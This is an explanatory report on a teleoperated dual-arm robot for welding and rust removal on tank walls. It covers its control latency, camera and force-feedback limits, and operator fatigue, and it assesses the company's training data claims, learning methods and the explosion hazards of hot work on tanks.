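*WeldAR* (2026), which describes a training system for beginners, lists four things a welder has to control: the torch's distance from the steel, its angle to the surface, its angle along the seam and its speed. In a flat video picture, distance is the hardest of these to judge. Two cameras side by side restore some depth, because a near object shifts more between the two pictures than a far one. The depth error is roughly

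Δ*z* = *z*² *e* / (*f b*)

where *z* is the distance to the object, *e* the error in matching the two pictures, *f* the focal length in pixels and *b* the distance between the cameras. With cameras 6.5 cm apart and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an error of one pixel means almost 4 mm of depth at 50 cm, but only 0.6 mm at 20 cm. Cameras in the robot's head would be good enough for finding a bracket. For holding a torch at the right height, the operator needs a camera close to the tip or a measured distance on the display. Yoon and colleagues displayed the distance as a number that turned green within 20 mm of the steel, and the wire would not feed beyond that.

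The welding arc makes it even harder for the operator to see. A camera set for the brightness of the arc shows a glowing spot on a black background, and one set for the plate shows a white blur where the weld should be. Engineers can combine short and long exposures into one picture, or light the seam with a strong laser and filter out the other colours. Smoke and spatter also dirty the lens, so a robot working 15 m up needs a shutter or an air jet to keep it clear, or has to come down for cleaning.

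The camera's position also matters. Yoon and colleagues asked ten welders and ten students to weld stiffening plates to a virtual steel beam 6.8 m above the ground, using one robot arm to hold the torch and another to hold the camera. The participants tried five ways of controlling the camera and did best overall when it followed their head movements. With a camera tied to the torch, they spent more than twice as long looking around and lining up, largely because the beam or the robot's arm blocked the view. Steering the camera by hand made most of them dizzy.

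Across all five methods, participants spent about 42% of their time laying weld, 45% searching for a view or aiming the torch, and the rest driving the lift. Operators of the dual-arm robot may spend a smaller share of their time welding, because both of its arms hold tools. If its three unexplained degrees of freedom include a neck, the head can turn, but it probably can't lean around an arm blocking its view.

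### Feeling the steel

A person grinding by hand feels how hard the disc presses and hears the motor slow down. A force sensor at the robot's wrist can measure this force, and motors in the operator's controls can reproduce it. CCTV did not mention such feedback.

Force feedback may matter less than one would expect. In *Bimanual Telemanipulation with Force and Haptic Feedback through an Anthropomorphic Avatar System* (2023), untrained people used a two-armed robot to pick up two objects and push a bar into a hole. Feedback made the work feel more immersive but did not raise the success rate, because people could judge contact by eye. Grinding force is harder to judge by eye, since a disc pressed with 30 N looks much like one pressed with 100 N.

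A more direct solution is to let the robot's arm yield. Under stiff position control, an arm keeps pushing toward the commanded point even if steel is in the way. Under compliant control, it gives a little when it meets resistance. The Maniformer team had an experienced operator wipe a whiteboard 30 times with each type of control. The compliant arm succeeded every time and the stiff one 80% of the time, and in sample runs the peak force fell from 94 N with stiff control to 29 N with compliant control. Wiping a board is a fair stand-in for grinding a wall. Under the earlier assumptions about the dual-arm robot's grip, a 94 N push 1 m above the lower wheels would require about 315 N of extra magnetic pull to prevent peeling, while a 29 N push would require less than 100 N.

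*Contact Tooling Manipulation Control for Robotic Repair Platform* (2024) describes a way to divide this kind of work between person and machine. The machine controls how hard the tool presses on the surface, and the person steers the tool across it. This suits rust removal because an operator can easily see where the rust is but not how hard the disc is pressing.

### What "millisecond-level" leaves out

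CCTV, Xinhua and Jiangxi Daily all described the response as "millisecond-level", without giving a number or explaining what it covers. The phrase could truthfully describe one link, such as the time a command takes to travel down a cable. The operator experiences the whole loop, for which the Maniformer team gives the formula

*T*(total) = *T*(command) + *T*(processing) + *T*(slowest moving part) + *T*(video)

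Distance adds very little delay on a building site, because a signal in an optical fibre covers a kilometre in about 5 millionths of a second. Smoothing the operator's movements can add much more, because a filter needs several readings to distinguish a hand tremor from a deliberate movement. The Maniformer team found filters that took less than 0.01 milliseconds to compute but made the robot lag by more than 200 milliseconds at some speeds of movement.

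In *MIRROR* (2026), the humanoid received its commands 55 milliseconds after the cameras picked up the operator's movement, but its body lagged behind the operator's by 170 to 250 milliseconds. *Teleopit* (2026) reports delays of 50 to 150 milliseconds over Wi-Fi for different parts of its system. The android's arm in *Cybernetic Android Avatar "Yui"* (2026) lagged by 870 milliseconds. For the dual-arm robot, a reasonable guess is a total delay of 100 to 300 milliseconds.

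At a welding speed of 300 mm/min, the torch moves 5 mm a second, so it travels 1 mm during a 200-millisecond delay. The operator's reaction time, typically about 200 milliseconds according to *ExtremControl* (2026), adds another 1 mm before a correction takes effect. If the torch is drifting away from the seam at an angle of 10°, it goes about 0.35 mm further off course over those 2 mm. This is tolerable in a filling pass, but less so in the root pass.

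Delay is more dangerous when the arm moves faster. Chen and colleagues limited their arms to 150 mm a second in open space and 80 mm a second near contact. During a 200-millisecond delay, the tool travels another 30 mm at the higher speed or 16 mm at the lower one, far enough to drive a torch into the wall.

When the picture lags, people also overshoot, wait to see what happened and then correct. In the Maniformer study, operators moved a simulated robot hand to targets 2 cm in size. Their average time doubled from 13 to 26 seconds with 200 milliseconds of added delay, and rose to 62 seconds with 800. Once the total delay was below about 100 milliseconds, reducing it further made little difference.

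An operator can safely wait for the picture to catch up when the robot is picking up a box, but a torch that stops during a weld keeps melting the same spot. At the settings used earlier for a wire process, the arc puts 3.2 kilojoules into the steel every second, so a one-second pause puts the heat meant for 5 mm of seam into one spot. An operator who steers a weld by hand therefore needs either a short delay or a machine that keeps the torch moving.

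### Copying, scaling and sharing

Direct copying works best for large movements, such as reaching around a pipe or bringing a probe to the wall. It is less suited to laying a weld bead, because the robot also copies the operator's tremor. Manual welders steady themselves by resting a hand or forearm on the workpiece, which is difficult for someone holding a controller in the air.

Scaling the movement down reduces tremor. At *s* = 0.2, half a millimetre of shake at the hand becomes 0.1 mm at the torch, and the hand moves at 25 mm a second instead of 5, which is easier to keep even. But a 50 cm sweep of the hand covers only 10 cm of seam, and then the operator has to stop and reposition. This makes scaled movement sensible for a short repair but not for a long seam. One pass along the hypothetical tank's 820 m of seam would take 8,200 sweeps, each with a start and a stop where flaws can form.

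In shared control, the machine contributes part of the movement. Chen and colleagues blend the two commands with

*u* = *α u*(human) + *β u*(robot), where *α* + *β* = 1

and change the weights from one stage of the job to the next. The operator has most of the control while choosing a target, and the machine takes over for alignment and contact. Another method leaves the person in charge but makes the controls push back. *An Open-Source ROS 2 Framework for Shared Control in Surgical Teleoperation* (2026) cites evidence that such guiding forces make people faster and more accurate with less effort. Engineers call the invisible guide a virtual fixture, by analogy with a ruler held against a pencil. The guide has to be in the right place, though: if the computer's model of the seam is 2 mm off, it will steadily push the operator 2 mm off the joint.

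On a long seam, the machine could follow the groove with its own sensor while the operator chooses where to start, watches the molten pool and stops the arc if something looks wrong. This would also avoid most of the problems caused by delay, because a sensor ahead of the arc gives the operator several seconds to correct the planned path. *Virtual reality human-robot collaborative welding* proposed a similar arrangement, in which a person watches the work through a VR headset while a six-joint arm moves the torch in a weaving motion.

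Chen and colleagues measured how much sharing control with the robot helps. In a laboratory, ten people used the robot to drill into a concrete plate. None had steered a robot in VR before, and they had 20 minutes to get familiar with the system and three practice runs. Each person made ten attempts steering entirely by hand and ten in which the machine aligned the drill and made the hole. The robot then made 100 attempts alone. Times and errors in the table cover successful attempts only.

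| Who did what | Success | Average time | Position error | Tilt of the hole |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person steered everything | 53% | 92.5 s | 36.4 mm | 15.0° |
| Person approached, machine aligned and drilled | 82% | 38.7 s | 23.3 mm | 2.2° |
| Machine did everything | 96% | 15.0 s | 15.0 mm | 1.8° |

The gap was even wider when people had to place a bracket on the far side of the plate, which required turning the whole arm around. They succeeded in 4% of attempts when they steered alone and in 81% with the machine's help.

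Commands reached the robot in only 45 milliseconds, so delay alone can't explain these results. The participants had more trouble judging position and angle through a headset. The robot working alone did best because the laboratory was tidy and the team had calibrated everything in advance. When Chen and colleagues disturbed the drilling beyond what the programmed routine could correct, shared control worked better.

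None of the three modes was accurate enough for welding. Even the automatic mode missed by 15 mm on average, mostly because the depth camera could locate the target only to within about 12 mm.

Sharing control is also the most plausible way to grind with one hand while welding with the other. If the robot copied one operator's arms, that person would have to scrub back and forth with one hand while moving the other at a steady 5 mm a second, which is hard to do. Either a second person or the machine has to control one of the arms.

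### Training and fatigue

Welding experience carries over to remote work. In Yoon and colleagues' test in a virtual building, experienced welders finished faster, covered more of each seam and bumped into things less often than students, although they had played fewer VR games and averaged only about two years of welding. A tank builder would probably do better to teach its welders to use a headset than to teach gamers to weld. However, the test involved no real arc or molten steel, and the team did not compare the virtual welds with welds made by hand.

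*Haptic bilateral teleoperation system for free-hand dental procedures* (2025) offers a rough comparison with manual work. People guiding a remote dental tool with force feedback were slower than the 115.5 seconds typical of the same procedure by hand, but their second attempt took 20% less time than the first, and the third was another 23% faster. Longer training brings larger gains. Over five to seven weeks, six of the Maniformer team's operators, who steered robots by watching a screen, went from 180–400 successful items an hour to 790–1,030. Experienced operators overlap movements that beginners make one at a time.

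When the Maniformer team timed how long people could work before feeling discomfort, the average was 62 minutes with an ordinary screen and 19 minutes with a VR headset. The headset average leaves out two sessions that ended after 3 and 8 minutes, and including them lowers it to about 16. According to *Vision in Action*, one cause of the discomfort is delay. A good headset updates a game within 10 milliseconds of a head movement, but a robot's camera has to turn physically, so the picture lags behind the head and can make the wearer sick.

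This reduces the benefit of unlimited cable power. If an operator works for 19 minutes and then rests for 10, an eight-hour shift contains just over five hours of operation. Two operators could keep the robot working by taking turns, but that would double the number of operators per robot. A screen would be better for long, machine-guided seams, and the headset could be kept for awkward joints where the operator has to look around.

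### When the link fails

A grip button that stops the arm when released is a good safeguard against a distracted operator, but if the link is broken, the release signal can't reach the robot. The robot therefore needs its own timer that stops the arms when commands stop arriving. At 50 commands a second, one is due every 20 milliseconds. A timer that allows five to go missing would react after 100 milliseconds, during which a welding torch moves 0.5 mm and an arm at Chen and colleagues' top speed moves 15 mm.

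The robot should switch off the welding arc or lift the grinding disc off the steel before it freezes its arms and holds still with its wheels locked. A torch that stops moving with its arc burning can melt through the plate, and a grinder that stops moving with its disc spinning cuts a groove. Chen and colleagues' drill already had a similar safeguard. If its motor drew more than 5 amperes for over two seconds, a sign of jamming, the controller stopped pushing and pulled the drill out without waiting for a person.

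Their system also ranks commands in case they conflict. The emergency stop comes first, followed by limits on force and workspace, the operator's commands, and the automatic routine. An operator can take over from the automatic routine at any moment but can't make the robot push harder than the force limit. The emergency stop took about 120 milliseconds to act. Getting a stranded robot down is left to the site's emergency plan.

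Losing only the video can be worse than losing the whole connection, because the arms still respond to the controls while the operator watches a frozen picture. The operator may not notice, since a still image of a wall looks much like a live one. A running clock in the corner of the display would show that the picture had frozen, and the robot could stop automatically whenever the last picture is more than a few tenths of a second old.

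Reconnecting can also be dangerous. If the robot always matches the absolute position of the operator's hand, and the hand dropped 30 cm while the link was down, the arm will suddenly move 30 cm when the link returns. Chen and colleagues' formula avoids this if the system takes new starting positions for the hand and tool after every interruption. The arm then stays where it is until the operator squeezes the grip again.

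## What the AI model does and what it was trained on

RobotPlusPlus records the operators' movements to train its AI model, 网易 reported in June. The company expects the robot to do most jobs alone once the software is mature, with an engineer stepping in only when something goes wrong.

According to CCTV+, the company's Pu Xiao called the model the country's largest for special-purpose robots and said that a mass of data had made the robot "increasingly intelligent". Xinhua more cautiously called the model "reportedly" the most data-rich of its kind. A model's size usually means its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training, but Pu gave figures only for the data.

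RobotPlusPlus probably did not build the whole model itself. 网易's *10 年机器人老兵* (2026), an August interview with Xu first published on the tech site GeekPark, reports that the company refuses to develop the underlying "brain" and uses the best one available. This fits with Pu's claim if the company trains an existing model further on its own records. Other robot makers do this. For example, the humanoid maker Unitree further trained a model that understood images and text on records of robots handling objects, according to 青山's *宇树宣布开源VLA大模型UnifoLM-VLA-0* (2026).

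Xu told Xinhua that every job at height supplies data for the next version of the model. The robots upload their records, the company retrains the model, and the robots later receive an update. None of the reports describes a robot that learns while on the wall. That suits welding, because a new version may move the torch differently from the version that passed the procedure test. A tank builder would want to approve one version and keep it until the next test.

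### Finding rust, planning a route, moving the arms

To remove rust by itself, a robot has to recognise the rust (perception), decide where to drive (route planning) and guide the tool over the steel (arm control). A company can automate any one of these without the others, and the evidence for each is different.

| Ability | Other machines from RobotPlusPlus | The dual-arm robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
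| Perception | Camera image with rust, dust and sound paint marked in colour | Company description only |
| Route planning | Autonomous navigation on several hull-cleaning crawlers | No reported demonstration |
| Arm control | No arms on the crawlers | A person's movements, copied by the arms |

The evidence on perception comes from a Jiangxi Daily reporter's visit to the company's factory in July. The newspaper described a ship-cleaning robot whose software colours the camera image red for rust, yellow for dust and green for sound paint. The robot then plans its own route and decides which areas need heavy or light treatment. The newspaper said it can also make its own decisions about ship types and forms of rust it has never encountered, but a person was controlling the machine that the reporter watched on the test wall. The article did not mention arms, but 网易 had described the dual-arm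 robot's abilities in similar words a few weeks earlier, so the two robots may share software or even be the same model.

Neither article gives an error rate, and even a low rate can cause a lot of damage. The tank in the earlier example has 1,500 m² of wall and 20 m² of scattered rust. If the software finds 95% of the rust but mistakes 2% of the sound paint for rust, it will mark 19 m² correctly and about 30 m² wrongly, so most of the grinding would destroy good paint. Such mistakes are likely where the primer is red-brown, as it often is on steel. An operator could catch many of them by checking the coloured image before the robot starts.

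The evidence for route planning is stronger, although it comes from crawlers rather than the humanoid. ROBOT++ lists an autonomous mode for its V40 and V45 hull cleaners, and says one person can watch two of its B20 surface-roughening crawlers because they navigate and change lanes by themselves. Its grinding, welding and thickness-measuring crawlers were still remotely controlled while autonomy was in development. One exception is a wind-turbine inspection crawler, which uses a laser to follow weld seams. The company seems to have automated driving first on machines whose tools need little guidance.

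If 200 patches of rust lie at random on the example tank, a well-planned route past all of them is roughly 400 m long and takes about 2 hours at 3.75 m a minute. Visiting them in random order would mean driving about 5 km, which takes about 22 hours. Conventional route-finding software can plan such a route without a vision-language-action model, as long as the robot can track its position. The power cable complicates the planning, because it will wrap around the tank if the robot keeps circling.

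CCTV showed only a person steering the arms. In June, the company said its robots still relied mainly on teleoperation. ITBear wrote in July that they had developed from remote-controlled tools into agents that make their own decisions, predict defects in equipment and plan complex routes, but that article announced a funding round and described no test. The company's statement is more believable because it is more specific and less flattering.

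### Testing the April figures

Pu supported his claim about the model by citing more than 100,000 hours of operation, 22,500 km of travel and over 5,000 km² of treated surface. Most of these records must come from the company's crawlers rather than the dual-arm robot. A single machine would need more than 11 years of non-stop work to reach 100,000 hours, and the company had built only a small batch of the dual-arm robots.

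The hours and the distance agree with each other:

22,500,000 m / (100,000 × 60 min) = 3.75 m/min

The brochure lists top speeds of 8 m a minute for the V40 and 10 m a minute for the V45. An average of 3.75 m a minute is plausible for machines that slow down, turn and stop.

The area doesn't fit. A machine that treats a strip of width *w* over a distance *s* covers an area *A* = *w s*, so

*w* = 5,000,000,000 m² / 22,500,000 m = 222 m

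With a typical 30 cm cleaning head, the robots would have had to average 167 km/h on ships to treat 5,000 km² in 100,000 hours.

The number of ships leads to the same conclusion. If a large cargo ship is treated as a box 240 m long, 40 m wide and 20 m high, its sides and bottom have an area of about 21,000 m². At that size, 5,000 km² would equal about 240,000 hulls, but the company claims to have cleaned just over 10,000 large ships.

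The published area is probably a thousand times too large. If the true area was 5 million m², the strip would be 22 cm wide, a reasonable average for 30 cm heads that overlap their passes and sometimes move without cleaning. The implied working rate would be 50 m² an hour, which is within the brochure's range for the V45.

The mistake was already in the Chinese broadcast. CCTV quoted Pu as comparing the area to two and a half cities the size of Shenzhen, which covers about 2,000 km². Someone may have divided the square metres by a thousand, the factor for converting metres to kilometres, instead of by a million. The Chinese terms are also easy to confuse, since 千平方米 means a thousand square metres and 平方千米 means a square kilometre. The corrected total is still large, equal to the outer wall area of more than 3,000 of the example tanks.

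### A hundred thousand hours or two million

In July, an investor quoted by ITBear said the company had 2 million hours of industrial data, twenty times the April figure. Work done in the 100 days between the two reports can't explain the increase. Adding 1.9 million hours in that time would have required about 800 robots working around the clock, and the undated brochure puts the number in use at more than 500.

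The two figures probably measure different things. RobotPlusPlus told Cyzone that a 100,000-tonne ship typically takes about 20 of its machines three days. If each of the more than 10,000 ships took that much work, the fleet has worked about 600,000 machine-days. Two million hours would be 3.3 hours per machine-day, which is plausible for everything the robots have recorded since the company began collecting data in 2019. One hundred thousand hours would be 10 minutes per machine-day. So the April figure may be the part of the archive that the company selected for training, and the July figure the whole archive. The company could also have reached the larger number by including simulated work or counting several sensors on one robot separately.

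Neither total shows how much the model has learned. In 虎嗅网's *拆解具身的100万小时* (2026), a panel of robot and data specialists discussed the industry's habit of announcing "a million hours" of data. Peng Pai of the robotics company Coowa argued that nobody can yet verify how many hours a capable robot needs, because many estimates are converted from the amounts of text used for language models. Peng said that driving 100 km on an ordinary empty road may teach a vehicle almost nothing, while one plastic bag at a market crossing can reveal conflicting readings from its laser scanner and cameras.

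Much of a hull cleaner's 22,500 km is like driving on an empty road. It moves in parallel lanes over flat steel, and one lane looks much like the next. The valuable data comes from moments when a wheel slips on loose rust, a bracket blocks the way or old paint doesn't come off. Counting these events would be a better way to assess the training data than counting hours.

RobotPlusPlus has an unusual advantage in collecting data because its customers pay for the work that generates it. Many robotics companies have to pay people to produce demonstrations. Xu Huazhe, a Tsinghua researcher who founded a household-robot company, put the market price at several hundred yuan an hour, Huanqiu reported in September. (He is not RobotPlusPlus's Xu Huayang.) A million hours would cost hundreds of millions of yuan, and Xu Huazhe considers the industry's pursuit of such totals overrated. But that price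 is for data made to teach robots, and a crawler's driving log is not equivalent to such data, even if it is free.

### Learning from demonstrations and from trial and error

A vision-language-action model receives camera images, an instruction such as "grind the rust beside the seam", and usually the current positions of the robot's joints. Large models are too slow to compute motor commands one at a time, so engineers often have them produce a short sequence of commands at once. For arms with 12 joints in total, each receiving 50 commands a second, half a second of movement takes 300 numbers.

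In imitation learning, the model practises on recordings of people doing the job. For each moment, it predicts what the operator did next, and the training program adjusts its parameters to reduce the error, for example

*E* = average of |*a* − *π*(*o*, *l*)|²

where *o* is what the robot sensed, *l* the instruction, *a* the operator's actual movement and *π*(*o*, *l*) the model's prediction. After enough recordings, the model can produce similar movements in similar situations.

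Teleoperation is a convenient source of recordings because the operator's movements are already ones the robot can carry out, but the recordings also contain the operator's errors. An operator who sees the camera image 200 milliseconds late reacts to where the torch was 200 milliseconds earlier. If the company pairs each movement with the image the camera took at the same instant, the model learns to correct the torch too late. The company needs to pair each movement with the image that was on the operator's screen at that moment.

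Small errors can grow when the model is in control. If the torch drifts 2 mm off the seam, for example, the model has few recorded recoveries to draw on, because skilled welders seldom let this happen. Its next movement may then take the torch further away. The company's plan to let engineers take over when the robot fails could help, because each takeover would give the model an example of recovery. The 虎嗅网 panel similarly said that records should include why an attempt failed and how the robot recovered, as well as the path of the arm.

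Reinforcement learning is the technical name for learning by trial and error. The robot tries an action, receives a score, and gradually favours actions that lead to higher scores. Engineers usually have it maximise

*G* = *r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …

where *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the scores at successive steps and *γ*, a number slightly below 1, gives later scores less weight. A grinding robot might earn 1 point for each square centimetre of rust removed and lose 5 for each square centimetre of sound paint. A fast pass that removes 100 cm² of rust and 10 cm² of paint scores 50. A careful pass that removes 90 and 1 scores 85, so the robot learns to be careful.

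Imitation gives the robot a reasonable start, and trial and error can then make it better at the task than the people it copied. Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of the American company Physical Intelligence describe this as their approach in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*. *VLA 架构下的智能体演化* lists both methods among the building blocks of vision-language-action models.

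RobotPlusPlus wants to do much of the robot's trial and error in simulation, because it would be expensive and dangerous on a real tank wall. Xu told Cyzone that the company builds virtual worksites from its robots' photographs and from point clouds, which are sets of measured positions on a surface. The company also speaks of a "world model", which predicts how the surroundings will change when the robot acts. A robot can learn to steer around a pipe on a virtual tank, because that depends mostly on shapes. Grinding is harder to simulate because it depends on the hardness of the rust, the wear of the disc and the springiness of the arm.

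Welding poses a further difficulty because a camera can't detect lack of fusion, and the inspector's results arrive hours or days later. A model that learns only from images could learn to make welds that look right but aren't properly fused. To avoid this, the company would have to store the current, voltage and torch position for each stretch of seam and later match them with the inspection results.

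### What crawlers can teach a robot with arms

Crawler records should help the dual-arm robot most with recognising surfaces. The company's machines have worked on more than 10,000 ships and over 1,000 tanks, in different weather and on paint of different ages. Images from these jobs can be used to train a model to recognise rust, blisters and weld beads. The company would still need some new images, because a camera in the robot's head is further from the wall than one on a flat crawler.

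The records are also useful for planning routes, because they can show where cables snag, which obstacles stop a wheeled base and how much neighbouring passes need to overlap. This knowledge transfers fairly directly if the dual-arm robot's base resembles the earlier ones.

Grip data from flat crawlers is only partly useful for the humanoid. At the factory, a technician showed Jiangxi Daily's reporter a day's data from one robot, with curves for every turn, movement and change in torque. If the wheels turn further than the robot moves, they are slipping, and a model can learn which surfaces cause this. But flat crawlers seldom risk peeling off the wall from the top, so their records contain little about what happens when two outstretched arms pull the base away from the steel.

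Records from the company's crawlers largely lack arm and tool movements. A crawler's driver controls little more than speed and direction, while the dual-arm robot needs 12 joint angles for its arms alone. Most of the crawlers clean with water jets under a hood, at a fixed distance from the wall, so their records contain no examples of tilting a torch, weaving it across a groove or easing a grinding disc onto an edge. Records from the grinding and welding crawlers are more relevant and could suggest useful speeds, but those crawlers' tools also follow the path of the wheels.

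Deng told Jiangxi Daily that within two years (by 2028) the company aims to build a large database of "strong-contact" work, in which the tool presses hard on the surface. This goal suggests that the 100,000 hours contain little data of this kind.

The dual-arm robots can collect touch data themselves, but slowly at first. Ten robots, each operating for five hours a day, would produce 5,000 hours in 100 working days. That is 5% of the April total, but it might be more useful for training the arms than the other 95%. Touch data is scarce everywhere. The 虎嗅网 panel mentioned a dataset called FTP-1 with 3,000 hours of it, and blamed the shortage on sensors more than on models.

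Newer methods may reduce the data that a new robot needs. In July 2025, Tsinghua University and the company Shengshu presented Vidar, a model that predicts a video of the robot doing the task and then converts the video into arm movements. It learned from a very large collection of general videos and a smaller collection of robot videos. According to 环球网's *清华×生数科技Vidar模型改写机器人训练法则!*, it then adapted to a new two-armed robot with only 20 minutes of recordings from that robot. Two earlier models, RDT and π0.5, used about 80 and 1,200 times as much, or roughly 27 and 400 hours.

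If similar methods work on a tank wall, the small number of dual-arm robots would matter less. But a video shows where a grinder moves, not how hard it presses, and the 虎嗅网 panel gave the same reason for adding real robot data to videos of people. A few hours of recordings might teach the dual-arm robot to reach for a patch of rust, but it would probably need more to learn to press the disc with the right force.

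### Success rates on real tasks

RobotPlusPlus has published no success rates for its model. Results from other robots are a rough guide, though most are for easier work. Xu Huazhe reported that a model at the household-robot company succeeded 98.1% of the time with objects it had seen before and about 80% with new ones. 青山 reported that Unitree's model handled 12 types of complex task with a single set of learned behaviour, but gave no success rates.

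The gap between familiar and unfamiliar objects matters for a robot that moves from tank to tank. If the same rates applied to rust, the robot would fail on about 4 of 200 patches of a familiar kind and 40 of 200 of an unfamiliar kind. Jiangxi Daily's report that the company's robot can judge new forms of rust may be true, but it would be more useful to know how much more often the robot errs on them than on familiar ones.

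Robots have had some good results with pressing and cutting, but not using learned models. Chen and colleagues' robot drilled reliably on its own by following a programmed routine. The Maniformer team's compliant arm wiped a whiteboard without failing, but a person was steering it. These experiments show that robot arms can cope with contact, but neither tested whether a model can learn to control that contact.

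The best recent welding figure also comes from a more traditional system, the CSCEC subsidiary's steel-plant robots, which rely on laser measurement and stored templates. Their success suggests that it would make sense for the dual-arm robot to use a learned model to find the damaged area and bring the torch to it, and then a conventional controller with a seam sensor to guide the weld. The controller would also be easier to test, because its settings stay the same from one weld to the next.

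Grinding could be divided in a similar way. The model would choose the area and the path, while a fast force controller would keep the pressure steady. The 虎嗅网 panel expected this kind of split to last because a robot's low-level software depends on the speed and delays of its hardware.

Han Zheng, who heads the robotics company Sudu, said in the discussion Huanqiu covered that supposedly identical parts differ slightly between robots of the same type and that sensor delays vary. A 0.1° error at the shoulder can move a torch at the end of an outstretched arm by the thickness of the welding wire. An AI model that works on one dual-arm robot may therefore need calibration or a little extra training before it works equally well on another.

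How much labour the model saves depends on how often it fails. Suppose the robot spends five minutes on each patch of rust, and an operator needs ten minutes to rescue a failed attempt. If one attempt in five fails, the operator spends an average of two minutes per patch and can look after at most three robots. If one in fifty fails, the limit rises to 26, although several robots may need help at once.

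## Preventing falls, fires and explosions

Workplace accidents in China killed more than 18,000 people in 2025, 7% fewer than the year before. *Workplace accidents and deaths decline in 2025* (Jiang, 2026) cites this figure from the Ministry of Emergency Management, which covers all industries. *National Video Conference on Safety Supervision of Hazardous Chemicals* (China Chemical Safety Association, 2026) reports a steady decline in chemical accidents but gives no number.

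The introduction to *Safety specifications of special work in hazardous chemicals enterprises* (2022), Chinese standard GB 30871, links more than 40% of accidents in chemical production to "special work". Welding a used tank can involve five types of special work: hot work, entering confined spaces, work at height, lifting and using temporary electricity.

Chemical accidents in the United States killed 48 people in 2025, almost twice as many as in 2024, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis that the campaign group Coming Clean cites in *Serious chemical accidents are rising in the U.S. and getting more dangerous* (2026). *Seven Key Lessons to Prevent Worker Deaths During Hot Work* (2010), by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), reports that fires and explosions from hot work on tanks had killed more than 60 people since 1990, or about three a year.

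### Falls, fumes and bad air

A person who falls from the top of the hypothetical 16 m tank hits the ground at about 64 km/h. GB 30871 treats any job 2 m or more above the ground as work at height if the worker could fall. In a lecture for the China Chemical Safety Association, 齐 explains that the standard sorts these jobs into four grades by height. Wind of 8 metres per second, ice, or an average temperature of 5 °C or less moves a job up a grade, unless it is already in the highest. A winter job in Tangshan would usually move up a grade.

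Welding fumes contain metal particles fine enough to reach deep into the lungs. Grinding adds dust, and on an old tank this dust may contain lead or chromium from the paint.

The air inside a tank can be dangerous because rusting steel uses up oxygen and shielding gas displaces it. If a torch releases 15 litres of gas a minute into a closed space of 10 m³, the oxygen level falls from 20.9% to about 19.1% in an hour. Chinese rules count anything below 19.5% as a hazard. The hypothetical tank holds about 11,300 m³, so the same torch would hardly affect its average oxygen level, but heavy gases such as argon can collect in a pit or a corner.

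The Fushun Emergency Management Bureau's *抚顺东洲华宇腈纶部地下供暖管线更换工程“10·14”一般窒息事故调查报告* describes how bad air quickly overcame two workers in a pipe shaft at a petrochemical plant in October 2025, killing one of them.

The strongest safety argument for the dual-arm robot is that its operator works remotely, so they can't fall off the wall and don't breathe the air around the torch. That benefit is lost if someone has to climb up or go inside the tank to retrieve the robot.

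### An explosion in Arkansas

On 12 May 2009, three contractors were preparing to install a gauge pole in a petrol tank at a fuel terminal in Garner, Arkansas. The tank could hold 67,000 barrels, or about 10,700 m³, nearly as much as the hypothetical tank. It had a fixed dome and, beneath it, a floating roof, which is a lid that rests on the petrol to reduce evaporation. The contractors had to cut a hole in the floating roof for the pole.

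The three workers had one permit to enter the tank and a hot-work permit to use a cutting torch. The hot-work permit recorded a gas test at 7:00, when the shift began. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found no record of another test after the crew returned from lunch or when they began cutting. At about 14:30, the torch most likely ignited vapour inside the tank. The explosion blew off the dome and the top of the floating roof, and killed all three workers.

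The morning test could not protect them because the air in a tank can change within minutes. If a robot had held the torch while its operator sat far away, the three might have lived, but the tank would still have exploded.

The case is typical of the 11 accidents in the CSB bulletin. Nobody tested for gas in seven of them, and the testing was inadequate in the other four. At least six involved people working on top of or above a tank, often near a vent. Reports have shown the dual-arm robot only on walls, so it may not be able to take over many of the jobs with the worst accident records.

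TheBigRedGuide describes an accident closer to the robot's intended work. A welder stood on a ladder beside a tank partly filled with water and flammable hydrocarbons. Sparks ignited the vapour, and the explosion threw the welder off the ladder. The welder could have survived if a robot had done the job. The company had a permit system and had trained the welder, but nobody checked for gas before or during the work.

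Deng, the manager at RobotPlusPlus's factory, told Jiangxi Daily that replacing people with robots removes the danger of falls, poisoning and explosions at the source, but the operator's safety in an explosion still depends on distance. An explosion in Hawaii in 2008 threw a welder about 37 m and the tank itself about 9 m, so the operator's distance of 3 m in the factory demonstration would be too close if the tank might contain vapour.

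### New tanks and used tanks

A new tank, such as the one in Tangshan, has no chemical residue to ignite, so the main dangers are usually falls, fumes and dust. A remote-controlled robot is therefore well suited to such a tank.

Welding a new tank can still cause an explosion if it stands next to a full one. GB 30871 applies its strictest grade to hot work inside the containment wall around a major store of flammable chemicals, even if the tank being built or repaired is empty. In Ohio in 2008, oil flowing into one tank probably pushed vapour through a connecting pipe into another, where it escaped through a vent and ignited. The explosion killed two welders.

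Pumping out the liquid is only the first step in making a tank that has held chemicals safe to weld. One litre of petrol evaporates into roughly 200 litres of vapour, which can burn once it makes up about 1.4% of the air, so a litre of petrol can make 14 m³ of air explosive. The vapour would be too dilute to burn if it spread evenly through the hypothetical tank. But it is heavier than air and can collect at the bottom, where 14 m³ of explosive mixture would cover the floor to a depth of 2 cm.

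Some residues give off too little vapour for a gas test to detect. Kawasaki City's *屋外タンク貯蔵所のタンク屋根板から出火した火災* describes a fire in Japan in November 2025 that started while a contractor was welding a handrail to the roof of an opened oil tank. Heat passed through the roof plate and ignited oily residue on the inside. Workers noticed smoke 55 minutes after the welding began, and nobody was hurt. A robot welding the outside of a tank could start a fire inside in the same way, even if no sparks get in.

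Tanks that hold mostly water can also explode during welding. In July 2008, welding sparks at a paper mill in Wisconsin ignited gas in an 80-foot tank of recycled water, and the explosion killed three people. The gas was probably hydrogen produced by bacteria feeding on waste fibre in the tank.

Crews also have to close off every pipe through which more gas could enter. Clean Hydrogen Partnership's *Flash fire vessel containing rest process gases* (2025) attributes a fire at an American chemical plant to a crew that relied on one closed valve and did not test the gas in the vessel. A blank plate bolted into the pipe is safer than a closed valve, which can leak.

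A welding robot does not reduce the dangers of emptying a tank. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2022) describes an explosion that killed four contractors while a vacuum truck was emptying a tank through a hose that did not conduct electricity. Static charge can build up on such a hose and produce a spark. In January 2025, a fire injured two people as workers pumped chemicals from a storage tank into a road tanker, according to the Panjin Municipal Government's *盘锦双台子华诺化工有限公司“1·20”一般火灾事故调查报告*.

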